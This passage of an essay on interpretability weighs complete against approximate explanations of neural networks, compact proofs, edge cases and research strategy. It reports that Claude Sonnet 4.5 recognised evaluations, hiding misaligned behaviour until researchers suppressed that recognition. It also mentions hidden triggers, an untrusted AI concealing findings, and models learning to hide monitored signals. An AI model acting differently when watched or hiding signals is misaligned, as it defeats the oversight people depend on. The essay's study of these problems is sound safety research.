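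### What a complete interpretation has to contain

An interpretation that is exact on every input must describe the whole function. Few people need such precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for.

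Bushnaq considers the debate about completeness and length premature. In Bushnaq's analogy, people who wonder how GPT-4 can talk are like a 17th-century scholar who wonders how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs to know how a combustion engine works, but does not need a description of every plate and cable. For language models, the equivalent would be a sketch of a program that could talk and that a person could write by hand, without training a model. Most of the facts a model stores are irrelevant to this. Researchers need to find out how the model stores and uses facts, but after a few examples the rest would teach them little.

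One of the researchers behind the compact proofs replied that an explanation should be compared with the full record of the network's computation on every text it was trained on, not with the blueprint. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, that record has 2.4 × 10²³ steps, which makes it 30 trillion times as long as the list of weights. Someone who has only the weights must carry out all those steps to learn how the model behaves on the training texts. An explanation as long as the weights would still save an enormous amount of work if it made most of the steps unnecessary.

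By this measure, it matters little whether an explanation is shorter than the model. The same researcher also questioned the analogy. A scholar who knew that sparks ignite petrol and that the burning gas expands could follow a frame-by-frame description of the car and eventually be convinced that it can move. The remaining difficulty would be holding the whole explanation in one person's mind. The corresponding basic steps in a neural network are additions and multiplications, which people already know.

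Other commenters doubted that an illuminating sketch of GPT-4 exists. One asked how much performance the program could lose and how many lines it could have. Another was unsure whether anyone could explain how GPT-4 talks without being able to explain arbitrary parts of it accurately.

Whether understanding the engine is enough depends on the purpose. Bushnaq wants a science of how minds work, as a basis for aligning much more capable systems, and general principles might provide that. But someone who understands combustion engines does not know whether the brakes of a particular Corolla work. Similarly, knowing how language models generate text would not show that a particular model has no hidden trigger.

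A layered explanation could serve both purposes, with general principles at the top and details underneath. It would be no shorter in total, but a reader could stop early. Researchers have found larger structure of this kind in image-recognition networks, including small patterns that recur throughout a network. According to an article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, superposition has made similar structure much harder to find in language models.

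An explanation of one property can be far shorter than an explanation of the whole function. Suppose a network looks up a number in a random table with a million entries, and its last step replaces any number above 100 with 100. A full description of the function has to include the whole table, but the last step alone explains why the output never exceeds 100. Most properties that matter for safety are harder to isolate. Bushnaq, for example, doubts that present models have "goal circuits" one could simply look at, and expects goals to emerge only over many steps of a model's reasoning.

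### A million misses in a billion

An approximate explanation can be short, but the cases it omits may be the important ones. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. Risks often arise in these cases. They quote Bob Rehder, a professor at New York University, who warns that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and overlook exceptions.

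This problem may grow as models improve. Bushnaq points out that destroying 95% of GPT-2's mechanisms might change its output a great deal, while GPT-4 might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right with only 5% of its mechanisms left. An explanation could then omit nearly all of the model's mechanisms and still do well on average.

The usual scores can hide such losses. A commenter on Bushnaq's page gives the example of a model whose prediction error is 2. The error rises to 3 when a sparse autoencoder's approximation replaces some activations, and to 13 when those activations are set to zero. By the usual score, the autoencoder recovers 10/11 of the difference, or about 91%, even though a model with an error of 3 is much less capable than one with an error of 2.

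Suppose an explanation agrees with a model on 99.9% of inputs, and people use the model a billion times. The explanation is wrong on a million of those uses. If it predicts harmful output on a fraction q of inputs, the model's true rate of harmful output is between q − 0.001 and q + 0.001. This is accurate enough to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time from one that does so 1% of the time. But even if the explanation predicts no harm, the model could still produce a million harmful outputs, so the explanation can't rule out something that must not happen even once in a billion uses.

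Average agreement is also a poor guide if the inputs change. Suppose all the errors are on requests in one rare language, and these requests make up 0.1% of the test inputs. If the developer then launches the model in a country where a tenth of requests are in that language, the explanation may be wrong 10% of the time. An attacker can do even more damage by finding one input that the explanation gets wrong and using it every time.

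Average-case agreement is therefore enough when occasional errors are tolerable, the test resembles actual use, and nobody is deliberately choosing inputs on which the explanation fails. It can also be enough if the explanation reliably marks the inputs it does not cover, though this requires a guarantee that it is right on all the others. The developer could then have the model refuse the million uncovered requests, or have people review them. At one minute each, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours, a year's work for eight people.

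Compact proofs could in principle show that a failure never happens, or give rare but dangerous inputs more weight. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross explains that these proofs divide the inputs into cases, find the worst result in each case and combine the results. Either goal only requires combining the results differently, but the bounds may be much weaker.

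Hendrycks and Hiscott propose studying models from the top down instead, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress those patterns. But a high-level summary also omits edge cases. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on any short account of a model, mechanistic or not.

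### Explanations too long for one reader

People could use a terabyte-long explanation without reading all of it, as they do with an encyclopedia. Reading the whole text at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take nearly 1,300 years. But suppose it consists of 333 million pages of 3,000 characters, with summary pages that each cover 20 pages of the level below. A reader who starts at the top can then reach any page by reading eight pages.

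A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that this is not enough. To be sure of an answer, the reader must also know that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which requires all the detail. The commenter had hoped that good heuristic arguments would be enough in practice, but became less optimistic because of effects such as self-repair, in which other components compensate when researchers remove one.

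This problem is more serious when the parts interact more strongly. Suppose 1,000 parts that the reader has not examined can each change a score by at most 1% of the margin between two answers. Each part seems negligible, but together they could shift the score by ten times the margin. The reader can safely ignore them only with a bound on their combined effect. Programmers get such bounds by restricting what each module of a program can access, but ordinary training does not restrict a network this way.

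An AI system could read the whole explanation, but then people would have to trust that system. Any summary it writes may omit the edge cases. It may also have the same faults it is supposed to look for, or deliberately hide something.

Gross told Filan that it is hard to know how far to trust the labels in an early OpenAI project, which used one GPT model to describe the neurons of another. He would instead have an AI prove a bound on a model's performance. People could then judge the AI's understanding of the model by how short the proof is and how tight the bound is, without trusting the AI. Finding the proof may take any amount of computation, because only the computation needed to check it counts.

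The Alignment Research Center has given up on such proofs for large networks, but Gross said he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle. The biggest problems he sees come from small effects that mostly cancel. Some of these effects do nothing useful, and further training might suppress them. Others come from mechanisms that the network needs for something else. For example, features with random directions barely interfere with one another, but confirming this for a million features by checking every pair takes 500 billion comparisons. Gross suggests arranging the directions systematically, so that a general argument can replace the comparisons.

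Complexity theory offers another way to use a powerful but untrusted system. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised a method for checking claims such as "this Boolean circuit always outputs 1", which probably have no short written proof in general. The checker asks the system a series of partly random questions, and if the claim is false, the answers will almost certainly be inconsistent. But to answer correctly, the system has to add up values for every possible input, which is impossible for texts of realistic length unless someone finds a shortcut.

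Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture a Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which would give interpreters more hope if it were true. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of any intelligence within a certain "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is limited to most of the important behaviour. The principle allows people as much time as they need, along with concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no arguments for it and don't define the complexity class. They call on theorists to make the principle precise and prove or refute it. If even the weak form is false, they think interpretability researchers should consider changing direction.

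They compare the principle to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other. But simulating a network doesn't amount to understanding it. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any network's computation and learn very little from it. It would also be extremely slow: at one multiplication per second, computing a single token with a dense trillion-parameter model would take more than 31,000 years.

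The principle could be true even if large models have no short description. A model full of unrelated facts would not refute it, because people can understand each fact. If the principle is true, people can understand every important part of a long explanation, though they may not be able to hold all of it in mind at once. The weak form would help little with safety if the behaviour it leaves out included the dangerous edge cases.

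### Partial and complete aims

Researchers who debate whether to pursue complete interpretation disagree about how fast the work is progressing and how much a partial understanding is worth. They seldom appeal to lower bounds.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed course because they were disappointed with progress in reverse engineering, including their own. They cite superposition, self-repair and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Models also increasingly work over long conversations and with outside tools, which makes their behaviour more complicated than a single pass through the network. The researchers now choose tasks that are relevant to the safety of future systems and have measurable results, and they try the simplest methods first.

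Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

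The researchers understood very little of what happened inside the model, but they still showed that the tests were misleading. Their method only partly suppressed the recognition, so the true rate may have been higher than 8%. The method also could not show that the model had no other problems.

In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough for "robust guarantees". He says developers need a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and he does not consider the task "completely doomed". Nanda and colleagues want reverse engineering to continue as "one bet among several", and concede that it might work with more time and investment.

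A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of their article objected that demanding a foreseeable benefit steers people away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce AI risks substantially even if it never solves the whole problem.

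Gao, who works at OpenAI but was expressing a personal opinion, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the ambitious approach is making good progress. In 2022, an interpretability circuit for one simple behaviour contained more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, and did not explain the feedforward layers. In OpenAI's sparse models, half a dozen channels and neurons are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained these models to be easier to interpret.

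Gao also reports that every existing method scores zero under the strictest tests researchers can think of, which Gao takes to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress. The next goal could be a fully interpretable model on the scale of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018. Researchers might learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding "might not even be possible" but thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

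One commenter on Gao's article gives a further reason to keep trying. If developers use a simple internal signal of bad behaviour to correct a model, they also encourage the model to hide that signal. People who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it at the root, which might be harder for the model to evade. The commenter thinks this could succeed with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, the company Goodfire similarly aims to trace problems in models to their causes and fix them with precise edits, much as programmers debug software. Programmers routinely debug programs that none of them has read in full.
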